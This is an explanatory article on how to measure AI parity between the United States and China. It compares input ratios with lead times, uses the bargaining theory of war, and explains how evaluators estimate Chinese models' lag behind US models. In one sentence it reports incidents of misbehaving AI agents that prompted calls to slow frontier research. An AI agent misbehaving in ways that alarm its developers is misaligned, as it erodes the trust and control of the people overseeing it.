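# AI parity between rival states: lead time in months or ratio of inputs

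## What does it mean to say that two states are equal in AI?

Two rival states have AI parity when they are equal in artificial intelligence by some stated measure. People nearly always compare the United States and China, and they use two measures. One compares how much each state has of the inputs to AI, above all computer chips. The other is the number of months the state behind takes to match what the state ahead can already do. People call both measures "the gap", but the two can give opposite answers.

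Suppose Northland and Southland own identical data centres, but Northland's best AI model reached its present level six months before any model in Southland did. Suppose also that Upland owns five times as many chips as Lowland, but their best models are equally good and reached that level in the same week. Which pair is at parity depends on whether parity is measured by inputs, such as chips, or by lead time.

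If we compare chips, Northland and Southland are equal and Lowland is far behind. If we compare dates, Upland and Lowland are equal and Southland is behind. More facts about the four countries would not settle which comparison to use, because what "equal" should mean depends on what the equality is for.

### The two definitions

An **input ratio** is one state's quantity of an input divided by the other's at a single moment. If the two states hold quantities $K_1(t)$ and $K_2(t)$ on date $t$, the ratio is $R(t)=K_1(t)/K_2(t)$. The ratio is 5 for Upland and Lowland and 1 for Northland and Southland.

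A **lead time** is the time between when one state reaches a level of capability and when a second state reaches the same level. If the leader first reaches level $c$ on date $t_1(c)$ and the follower on date $t_2(c)$, the lead time is $L(c)=t_2(c)-t_1(c)$, also called the follower's **lag**. It is six months for Northland and zero for Upland.

The ratio of inputs is measured at a particular date, so anyone who can count both states' chips can calculate today's ratio. Lead time is the number of months between the leader and the follower reaching a particular level of capability, so nobody can calculate it until the follower reaches that level.

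Both definitions also depend on what is being compared. The ratio of inputs can favour different states depending on the input. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the United States is ahead in chips, while China has produced more energy every year since 2010 and also produces more of the top AI researchers, many of whom then go to work in America. Lead time similarly depends on the capability, since a state can be ahead in writing software and behind in robotics.

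### What goes into a model

Most of the argument about inputs is about **compute**, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and large data centres hold many thousands of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told Ostrovsky that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress".

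**Training** is the process that gives a model its abilities. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model for users also takes compute, as do the many experiments researchers do before committing to a big training run. The **frontier** is the highest capability that anyone has reached by a given date.

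RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a comparison with factories that helps explain how Lowland could reach the frontier with a fifth of the chips. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product as good as anyone's, but it can't make that product in large numbers or try many other designs at the same time. RAND points out that even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models.

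Two states can have equally good models but unequal amounts of AI at work. Suppose Upland has 100 units of compute and Lowland has 20, and each uses 10 to train its best model. If their methods are equally good, the models will be equal. Upland then has 90 units left for experiments and users, while Lowland has 10, so Upland's advantage in the remaining compute is nine to one, compared with five to one in total compute. RAND describes AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on the chips available to run them. In this example, Upland could run several times as many employees of the same quality as Lowland's.

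Northland and Southland have the same compute, so something else must explain Northland's lead. Northland may have put a larger share of its chips into training, or started sooner. It may also have better **software efficiency**, meaning its developers get more capability from a given amount of compute through better training methods, data or model design. Software efficiency is the main reason chip counts alone don't determine the order in which states reach a given capability. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories that are narrowing the gap with American ones by improving software efficiency.

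Osmonbekov also reports a less flattering explanation. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of **distillation**, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case American models. Analysts do not think this accounts for everything. Distillation complicates the idea of a lead time because a follower that uses it catches up sooner partly thanks to the leader. If the leader shut off access, the same follower with the same chips might fall further behind. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who studies compute, told Ostrovsky that he would expect a larger performance gap without distillation.

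### Why these two states

Little has been written about AI parity between states other than the United States and China. Part of the reason is that most of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and China is mobilizing to close the gap (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Experts in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) expect the future of the technology to depend significantly on what these two countries do. The United States already acts on the comparison through export controls that limit which chips China can buy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists those controls and limited capital as the reasons Chinese laboratories are short of compute. Export controls directly affect the input ratio. Their effect on lead time is indirect and may be much weaker, since a laboratory can protect its most important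 training run by giving less compute to everything else.

The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the White House expected the new forum to meet by November. In November, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding covers how armed forces use AI but doesn't limit how much AI either side builds or how quickly. An agreement that did would need a way to tell whether the two sides were still level, which would make a loose definition of equality dangerous.

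### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two rational states would ever fight. War destroys things both want, so there is always a peaceful division that would leave both better off. One of his answers is the **commitment problem**. No court or police force stands above states to enforce their promises, so a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later. A rival that sees the change coming may prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

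*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) works out how large the change has to be, and invented numbers can illustrate its model. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value, and each state would have a one-half probability of winning a war today. Fighting today is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year to each state, while a permanent even split is worth 0.50, so both prefer the split.

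Now suppose one state expects its chance of winning to rise to 80% next year. From then on it could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, which leaves its rival at most 0.36. The rival could get 0.40 a year by fighting now. The rising state could offer it everything in the first year as compensation, but if the rival cares enough about the long run, a one-off gift does not make up for a permanent loss, so the rival attacks. Both would have done better under the even split, and the rising state would gladly agree to it today, but both know it would break the agreement next year.

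Had the chance of winning risen only to 70%, the rival would have kept 0.44 a year by waiting, and peace would have held. Powell's general condition for war is that the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains of the total after each side has taken what it could secure by fighting. For patient states in this example the condition comes down to

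$$\Delta(1-d)>d,$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and $d$ is the fraction that war destroys. With $d$ at a fifth, the break-even point is a rise of 25 percentage points.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If power shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust their terms a little at a time, and neither faces a year in which waiting would leave it worse off than fighting. The more destructive war would be, the larger the shift must be to satisfy the inequality, and once $d$ reaches one half, no shift in the odds is large enough. This is somewhat reassuring where both states have nuclear weapons, although it assumes that the shift does not itself make war less damaging for the side that gains from it.

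Fearon adds that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. His example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this logic produced the war on its own, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war. The same caution should probably apply when the argument is used for AI.

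The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and concludes that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The argument carries over easily from 1914 to AI if AI can change the odds of winning as fast as its proponents expect, but it fails if new capabilities take many years to turn into military or economic strength, because the shift is then slow enough to bargain over.

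Agreeing to parity is a remedy for this. If neither state is about to become much stronger than the other, neither has a reason to act before it is too late. A proposed measure of parity therefore fails if it shows the two states as equal while a large shift in power is under way.

Either measure can show two states as equal when one has an advantage that could change the balance of power. Inspectors who counted chips in Northland and Southland would find perfect equality, even while Northland's better models changed the balance. Inspectors who compared the best models in Upland and Lowland would also find equality, even while Upland used its spare compute to run more experiments and perhaps pull ahead next year. Whether either failure matters in practice depends on how much power can shift within six months and how much a fivefold advantage in compute speeds up progress.

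The choice of measure also matters because of Fearon's other main explanation for war, which is private information. States know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have an incentive to misrepresent them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to well over 100%, so they could not both be right. Japan could not correct the Russian view, because the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and a detailed explanation would have given away the war plan. AI laboratories that keep their best models private put their governments in a similar position, so a measure that each state reports about itself would not help much.

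Fearon also suggests that the rising state could solve this problem by handing over or limiting the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. Chips suit this remedy fairly well, since a state can sell them, switch them off or decline to build more, but it is less obvious how a state would hand over a six-month lead.

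### The same dispute in two units

*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported in June 2026 that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead through too much regulation.

In October, Parrack (2026) took up nearly the same question in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. By then, a series of incidents with misbehaving AI agents had led several heads of AI companies to call for "pacing", which means deliberately doing frontier research more slowly than possible while continuing to put AI to use. Parrack argues that the United States can do this without losing its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much compute. On this view, the American lead of a few months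 in research matters less.

Sacks and Parrack agree that the American research lead is only months long, and Parrack even calls it "functionally illusory" if China can erase it by distilling or stealing American models. They disagree about which number to use to judge who is ahead. Sacks thinks a slowdown would use up the only lead the United States has, while Parrack thinks the United States has a second, more valuable lead.

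Parrack's essay describes the American advantage in compute as a "multiyear lead", which can mislead because it expresses a ratio of quantities as a length of time. Readers may then compare it with Sacks's six to nine months as if both measured the same thing. But a lead in compute is the time China would need to acquire the chips, not the time it would need to build an equally good model, which, as Lowland shows, it might have done already.

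## How is a lead in months estimated?

Analysts estimate a lead in months from test results, because nobody announces the date on which a country reaches a given level of AI capability. They choose a set of tests, run many models from both countries on them and reduce each model's results to one score. Then they plot each country's best score so far against the date and measure the gap between the two curves along the time axis. Each step involves a choice, and some of those choices change the estimate by several months.

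Two organisations publish their methods in enough detail to follow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US government. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both produce a **capability index**, a single score for a model estimated from its results on many tests.

### Choosing the tests

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It ran the model on nine **benchmarks**, fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

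In the results DeepSeek had already published, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old. So the choice of tests alone changed the estimated lag from two months to eight.

Part of the explanation is probably that developers can tune a model for public benchmarks. CAISI included two benchmarks that DeepSeek could not have practised on. PortBench is a private benchmark that CAISI built, and ARC-AGI-2 is a non-public set of abstract puzzles. V4 Pro scored 74% against Opus 4.6's 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, but trailed it by 16 percentage points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not pick benchmarks to suit the results, though choosing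 the list still required judgment.

Lags also differ within a single field. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The institute therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months.

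The estimate also depends on test conditions. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. For the capability tests, CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the leading American models so that fewer refusals would count as failures.

### Turning the results into one score

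**Item response theory**, a method from educational testing, can compare models that have not all taken the same tests because it estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Averaging the percentages would not work well, since a model that gets 40% on a hard benchmark may be better than one that gets 80% on an easy benchmark.

CAISI uses the simplest version, which gives each model $i$ a capability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

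$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. The chance rises to 88% if its capability is two units higher than the difficulty, and falls to 12% if it is two units lower. The capabilities ($\theta$) and difficulties ($\delta$) aren't known in advance, so a program looks for the values that best fit the whole grid of successes and failures. Tasks that only strong models solve come out as difficult, and models that solve difficult tasks come out as capable. Two models that took different tests can still go on the same scale if enough other models took both tests.

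The formula becomes easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$, so if we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels. A given difference in capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds, much as in chess ratings. For models with scores $S_A$ and $S_B$,

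$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B}=10^{(S_A-S_B)/400}.$$

V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released the day before V4 Pro, scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds of solving a task by $10^{460/400}$, or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1, a 93% chance of success. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 3.1.

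These factors vary with how hard the task is. The table applies them to three invented tasks, which V4 Pro solves 5%, 50% and 95% of the time.

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 14% | 43% |
| Middling | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Average of the three | 50% | 63% | 79% |

The bottom row shows the scores on a benchmark made of these tasks. A rise from 50% to 79% looks much smaller than a 14-fold increase in the odds. The real results are quite similar, with the three models scoring 44%, 60% and 78% on PortBench and 46%, 63% and 79% on ARC-AGI-2. A gap of 460 points can therefore correspond to fairly modest differences in benchmark percentages, because most benchmarks contain tasks that are too easy or too hard to separate the models.

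The formula fits less well elsewhere. On problems from a Princeton mathematics competition, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. A single $\theta$ cannot represent a model that is both far behind at porting software and level at competition mathematics, so V4 Pro's 800 is a compromise. CAISI weights its five domains equally, and someone who cared mainly about hacking would weight them differently and get a different result.

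The scores also have ordinary statistical error, which CAISI puts at 28 points either way for both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. If those errors are independent, the gap between the two models is about 420 to 500 points, or odds 11 to 18 times as high. This uncertainty is not small, but it matters less than the choice of benchmarks.

### What the Epoch index adds

Epoch works with each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on every task. That creates a complication that the table above has already shown: percentages rise slowly on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, and quickly on one where the tasks are all about equally hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* handles this by giving each benchmark $b$ a slope $\alpha_b$ as well as a difficulty $D_b$. A model $m$ with capability $C_m$ should then score

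$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

Epoch rates WeirdML and ARC-AGI as equally difficult, at 145.4 points, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Without the slope, the same improvement would look much larger on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

The points have no natural size or zero. If we doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, the predicted scores would be the same. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. We therefore learn little from a gap of 8 points until we know how long the leading models took to gain 8 points.

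*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks without using the models' release dates or compute. The highest scores from the fit still rose roughly in a straight line over time. This is useful for measuring lags because the trend comes from the data, not from an assumption built into the method.

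Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do. Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified than their index scores predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. But the index does seem to track something outside the benchmarks, since it correlates strongly with a model's **time horizon**, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

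A more technical worry applies to both indices. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human exam data for which statisticians designed the standard estimation methods. CAISI's fit uses 35 models, while a school exam might have thousands of candidates. Many of those models are also successive versions of one another, so they are hardly independent.

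Both indices place V4 Pro next to GPT-5, which is reassuring because they use different formulas and different sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI scores V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150.

### Looking back and looking forward

Once every model has a score, CAISI identifies each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than any earlier model from the same country. The lag is the time between the release of the follower's newest frontier model and the release of the leader's first model to score at least as high. For V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, that earlier model is GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. The lag is eight and a half months, which CAISI gives as about eight.

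A lead in months is a **backward-looking lag**, the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The **forward-looking lag** is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people who talk about "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking lag, because the forward-looking one is a forecast.

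The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. Suppose the follower is $G$ points behind, the leader has been gaining $g_1$ points a month and the follower will gain $g_2$. Then roughly

$$\text{backward-looking lag}=\frac{G}{g_1},\qquad \text{forward-looking lag}=\frac{G}{g_2}.$$

If V4 Pro matched GPT-5, the American frontier had gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 a month. If Chinese models also gained 54 points a month from then on, they would need eight and a half months to reach GPT-5.5's level. At 36 points a month, they would need nearly 13 months.

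We can compare the two lags at a past date, for which later scores are now known. On 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with a score of 144.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached almost exactly that score on 31 March, so the backward-looking lag was a little over four months. The first Chinese model to match or beat GPT-5's score was GLM-5.1, on 7 April 2026, so the forward-looking lag was eight months, about twice as long.

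That is only one date, and it came just after a big American release, which tends to make the forward-looking lag look long. But the example does show why it is a mistake to quote one lag as if it were the other. A government that wants to know how long it will keep its advantage needs the forward-looking lag, but nearly every published figure is backward-looking.

scaling01 tried to forecast the forward-looking lag in July 2026, just after the Chinese company Moonshot had announced its model Kimi K3. The leading American model in that analysis was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with an estimated index score of 161. Extending the Chinese trend line gave 7 March 2027 as the date when China would reach 161, with a 90% range from late December to mid-June. The essay reports this as a lag of 11 months, counting from Mythos Preview's release in April. Someone asking in July how long China still needed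 would have got under eight months from the same forecast.

Even the starting date is open to argument. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April, but its staff had been using a version since 24 February. Release dates are only a proxy for when each side reached a given capability level, and a poor one if one side holds its models back longer than the other.

### What to do between releases

Models come out every few weeks or months, and their scores almost never match exactly. For Kimi K3, scaling01 worked through several ways to deal with this. K3's score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The American frontier must have passed K3's level sometime between those two releases, but nobody released a model at that moment.

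One method is to count from the American model that scores just below K3, which overestimates the lag because K3 is better than that model. Counting from the American model just above K3 underestimates it. Another method is to fit a straight line through each country's frontier models and measure the distance between the lines. Epoch has sometimes treated a follower as having caught up with any model whose score is not statistically distinguishable from its own.

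| Rule | Where the count starts | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest American model below | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 5.3 months |
| Nearest American model above | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Trend lines for both countries | The lines themselves | 6.1 months |
| Statistical ties count as matches | Last day of GPT-5.4 Pro's lead, 22 April 2026 | 2.8 months |

The first three figures come from scaling01. The last figure assumes, as the error ranges in Epoch AI's index suggest, that K3 ties with GPT-5.4 Pro but not with the next model up, GPT-5.5 Pro. The longest lag is more than twice the shortest, though all the figures are for the same model on the same day.

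scaling01 prefers the trend lines, because they treat over- and underestimates evenly and show whether the gap is growing. CAISI fits them too, starting from OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model in its data that supported reasoning. Their weakness is that they describe a country's general position and smooth over sudden changes. If K3 was unusually good for a Chinese model of its date, a trend line would partly hide that.

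The nearest-model rules have the opposite weakness, because their estimates change only when a model's score passes that of another model. scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which Epoch later raised to 157.3. That difference equals about six weeks of American progress at the recent pace, yet neither figure in the table would change, since K3 is still between the same two models. Another point or so would have put K3 above GPT-5.4 Pro, and both figures would have dropped at once.

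The backward-looking lag also depends on which day we measure it. It grows by one day every day between Chinese releases and drops when a new Chinese model comes out, so measuring only on release days makes the follower look closer than it usually is. To avoid this, Epoch averages the lag over every day in a period.

The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* instead records a lag for every American model that a follower's new model is the first to match. Suppose a follower's best model stays at one level for months, and then a new one passes several older American models at once. The lag at the new model's own level may be six months, but the weakest of those American models had gone unmatched for much longer, and the post records that longer gap as well. This is why it has a data point of about ten months for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, even though the model itself was less far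 behind than that. The rule is close to defining lead time separately for each level of capability, and it makes recent figures comparable with older ones.

### How 8 points became four months

An **open-weight model** is one whose developer publishes its internal numbers, so anyone can download and run it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and most leading American ones are not. Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the frontier on the index, or four months.

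Those two numbers do not seem to belong together. Since September 2024 the frontier has moved up by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 8 points take

$$\frac{8}{14}\times 12\approx 6.9\text{ months}.$$

Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch treats ties. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it draws many random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the whole index for each sample. If the open-weight model scores higher than the older leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treats it as having caught up.

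Under the tie rule, an open-weight model can lose in up to 95% of the samples and still count as a match. Each such match starts the count at a later date, which shortens the lag. Epoch AI states that the average lag would be six months instead of four if the open-weight model needed the higher central score. The tie rule therefore accounts for two of the roughly three missing months.

The remaining month is within the margin of error. The 90% range for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months, so six months is at the lower end of that range. Epoch also starts counting on the last day before the frontier moved clearly ahead, the rule that gave the shorter of the two nearest-model figures for Kimi K3. And 14 points a year is a long-run average, so the pace between two particular dates may differ.

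Epoch's rule is clearly explained and is a reasonable way to measure how recently the leading model was not clearly better. Six or seven months is the better estimate of how long ago the frontier was at the open-weight models' present level. The rule also counts every tie in the follower's favour. Epoch could just as well have required the open-weight model to be significantly better before counting it as caught up, which would have made the lag longer than six months.

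A rule of this kind makes the follower look closer when its abilities are measured less precisely. The fewer tests a model has taken, the wider its range of plausible scores, and the more American models it ties with. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the score has a wider error range than any other model's. If the institutes had used Epoch's tie rule, that extra uncertainty could have shortened K3's estimated lag even if K3 had solved no more tasks.

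Epoch AI applied a much stricter standard than the 5% rule when it compared American and Chinese models and found an average lag of seven months since 2023. It treated two models as equal if they were within one point of each other, which is less than four weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The change of rule could account for two months of the difference between this lag and the four-month lag for open-weight models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so readers could easily take the two figures to mean that China has nearly halved its lag, though only some of that drop may be real.

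## How far behind US models are Chinese models?

Estimates of the Chinese lag in 2025 and 2026 range from about five weeks to about ten months. Many of them are compatible because they describe different models, skills or dates.

### The record up to June 2026

Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which has the longest record of the gap. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every frontier model on Epoch's index in that period was American. The average probably covers models only up to December 2025.

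The lag has varied considerably around its three-year average. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released four leading models that Epoch scored between 144.6 and 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April. By 1 December, when the last of the four came out, the lag was at least seven and a half months, and it had been growing by a day every day because the best Chinese score barely moved. Most of these scores could be off by about three points, so a small Chinese improvement might not show.

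The security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated in May that Chinese models were three to six months behind US models, based on public Elo ratings. Under this system, which is also used in chess, a model gains points when it beats another in a head-to-head comparison. People usually pick the winner by voting for the answer they prefer, so the ratings may reward a pleasant style as well as ability.

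CAISI's two evaluations from 2025 show in which areas Chinese models trailed American ones, but not by how many months. In September, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and its advantage was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

In December, CAISI published its results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it came out on 6 November. K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8%. On a set of hacking challenges it scored 40%, against GPT-5's 73.5%, and it also trailed Anthropic's Opus 4, released five and a half months before it. It beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics competitions. A single figure for K2 Thinking's lag would therefore average a lag of five and a half months or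 more in hacking with no lag in some school mathematics.

In 2026, officials began to estimate the lag in months. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind US models. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking.

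*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI put the lag of open-weight models in hacking at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. On narrow tasks, V4 Pro performed somewhere between Opus 4.5, which was five months old when V4 Pro came out, and GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old.

DeepSeek's own estimate lies between the extremes. According to Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates*, the company put V4 three to six months behind the best models. Its published test results suggested a gap of two months, so DeepSeek apparently didn't fully trust those results either.

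| Period or release | Estimate from | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | General capability | 7 on average (4–14) |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Public Elo ratings | 3–6 |
| Most of 2025 | UK AISI, quoted by Clark | Hacking, open-weight models | 6–10 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, reported by Daily AI Bites | V4, its own judgement | 3–6 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro, general capability | 8 |
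| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI, quoted by Clark | Hacking, open-weight models | 4–7 |

CAISI's overall figure fell from eight months to six between April and June, but some of this apparent catching up may come from a change of tests. The June evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly. On PortBench, CAISI's private software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro's 44%.

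### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, it was by far the largest open-weight model. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fable 5 was five weeks old at the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one week old. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap within weeks.

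Moonshot's own results were strong but didn't show a Chinese lead. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 found that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. None tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents, and they included almost no serious mathematics.

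The shortest lag, scaling01's estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 months, is based on a score that Moonshot did not produce. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, averages several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Cross (2026) reported in September, in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*, that K3 scored three points below Fable 5. This put K3 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days before K3, or about 1.6 and 1.2 months.

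On Epoch's index, scaling01's preliminary score for K3 gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months by the same method. If the trend on each index continues, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

scaling01 prefers Epoch's index for general capability, mainly because Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand and ignores how hard each benchmark is. Agents and short coding problems make up 58% of its total. These are areas in which K3 was strong. In research-level mathematics, by contrast, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from seven months earlier. K3's lag therefore ran from zero in front-end coding to more than seven months in difficult mathematics.

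The lower figure is still valid for some purposes. scaling01 accepts that the Artificial Analysis index ranks models roughly as users experience them, because it focuses on economically useful work. A company choosing a coding assistant in July might reasonably have treated K3 as a month or two behind, while a government worried about what the strongest models could do in any field had better reason to use the longer lag.

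scaling01 is a single pseudonymous analyst who wrote after about a day of independent testing, but other evidence supports the same conclusions. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* also places the model just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many benchmarks, which supports the short lag on such tests. Epoch later gave K3 a higher score, but the lag remained 4.4 to 5.3 months. In hacking, British and American government testers found K3 well below the leading American models, which is consistent with the British estimate of four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

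The forward-looking estimate has less support. scaling01 extended the trend for all Chinese models and estimated that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after its release. Extending the trends of individual companies gave 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai, which would mean late December 2026 for both.

These forecasts depend heavily on Mythos Preview's score, which Epoch had not measured. scaling01 estimated it at 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166, by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so that eight-point range equals about seven months of its progress, nearly as long as the forecast lag.

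### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who chooses the tests. Developers publish results that flatter their models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was two months behind on DeepSeek's tests and eight months behind on CAISI's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it weeks or a couple of months behind, but on PortBench it was well below Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old by then.

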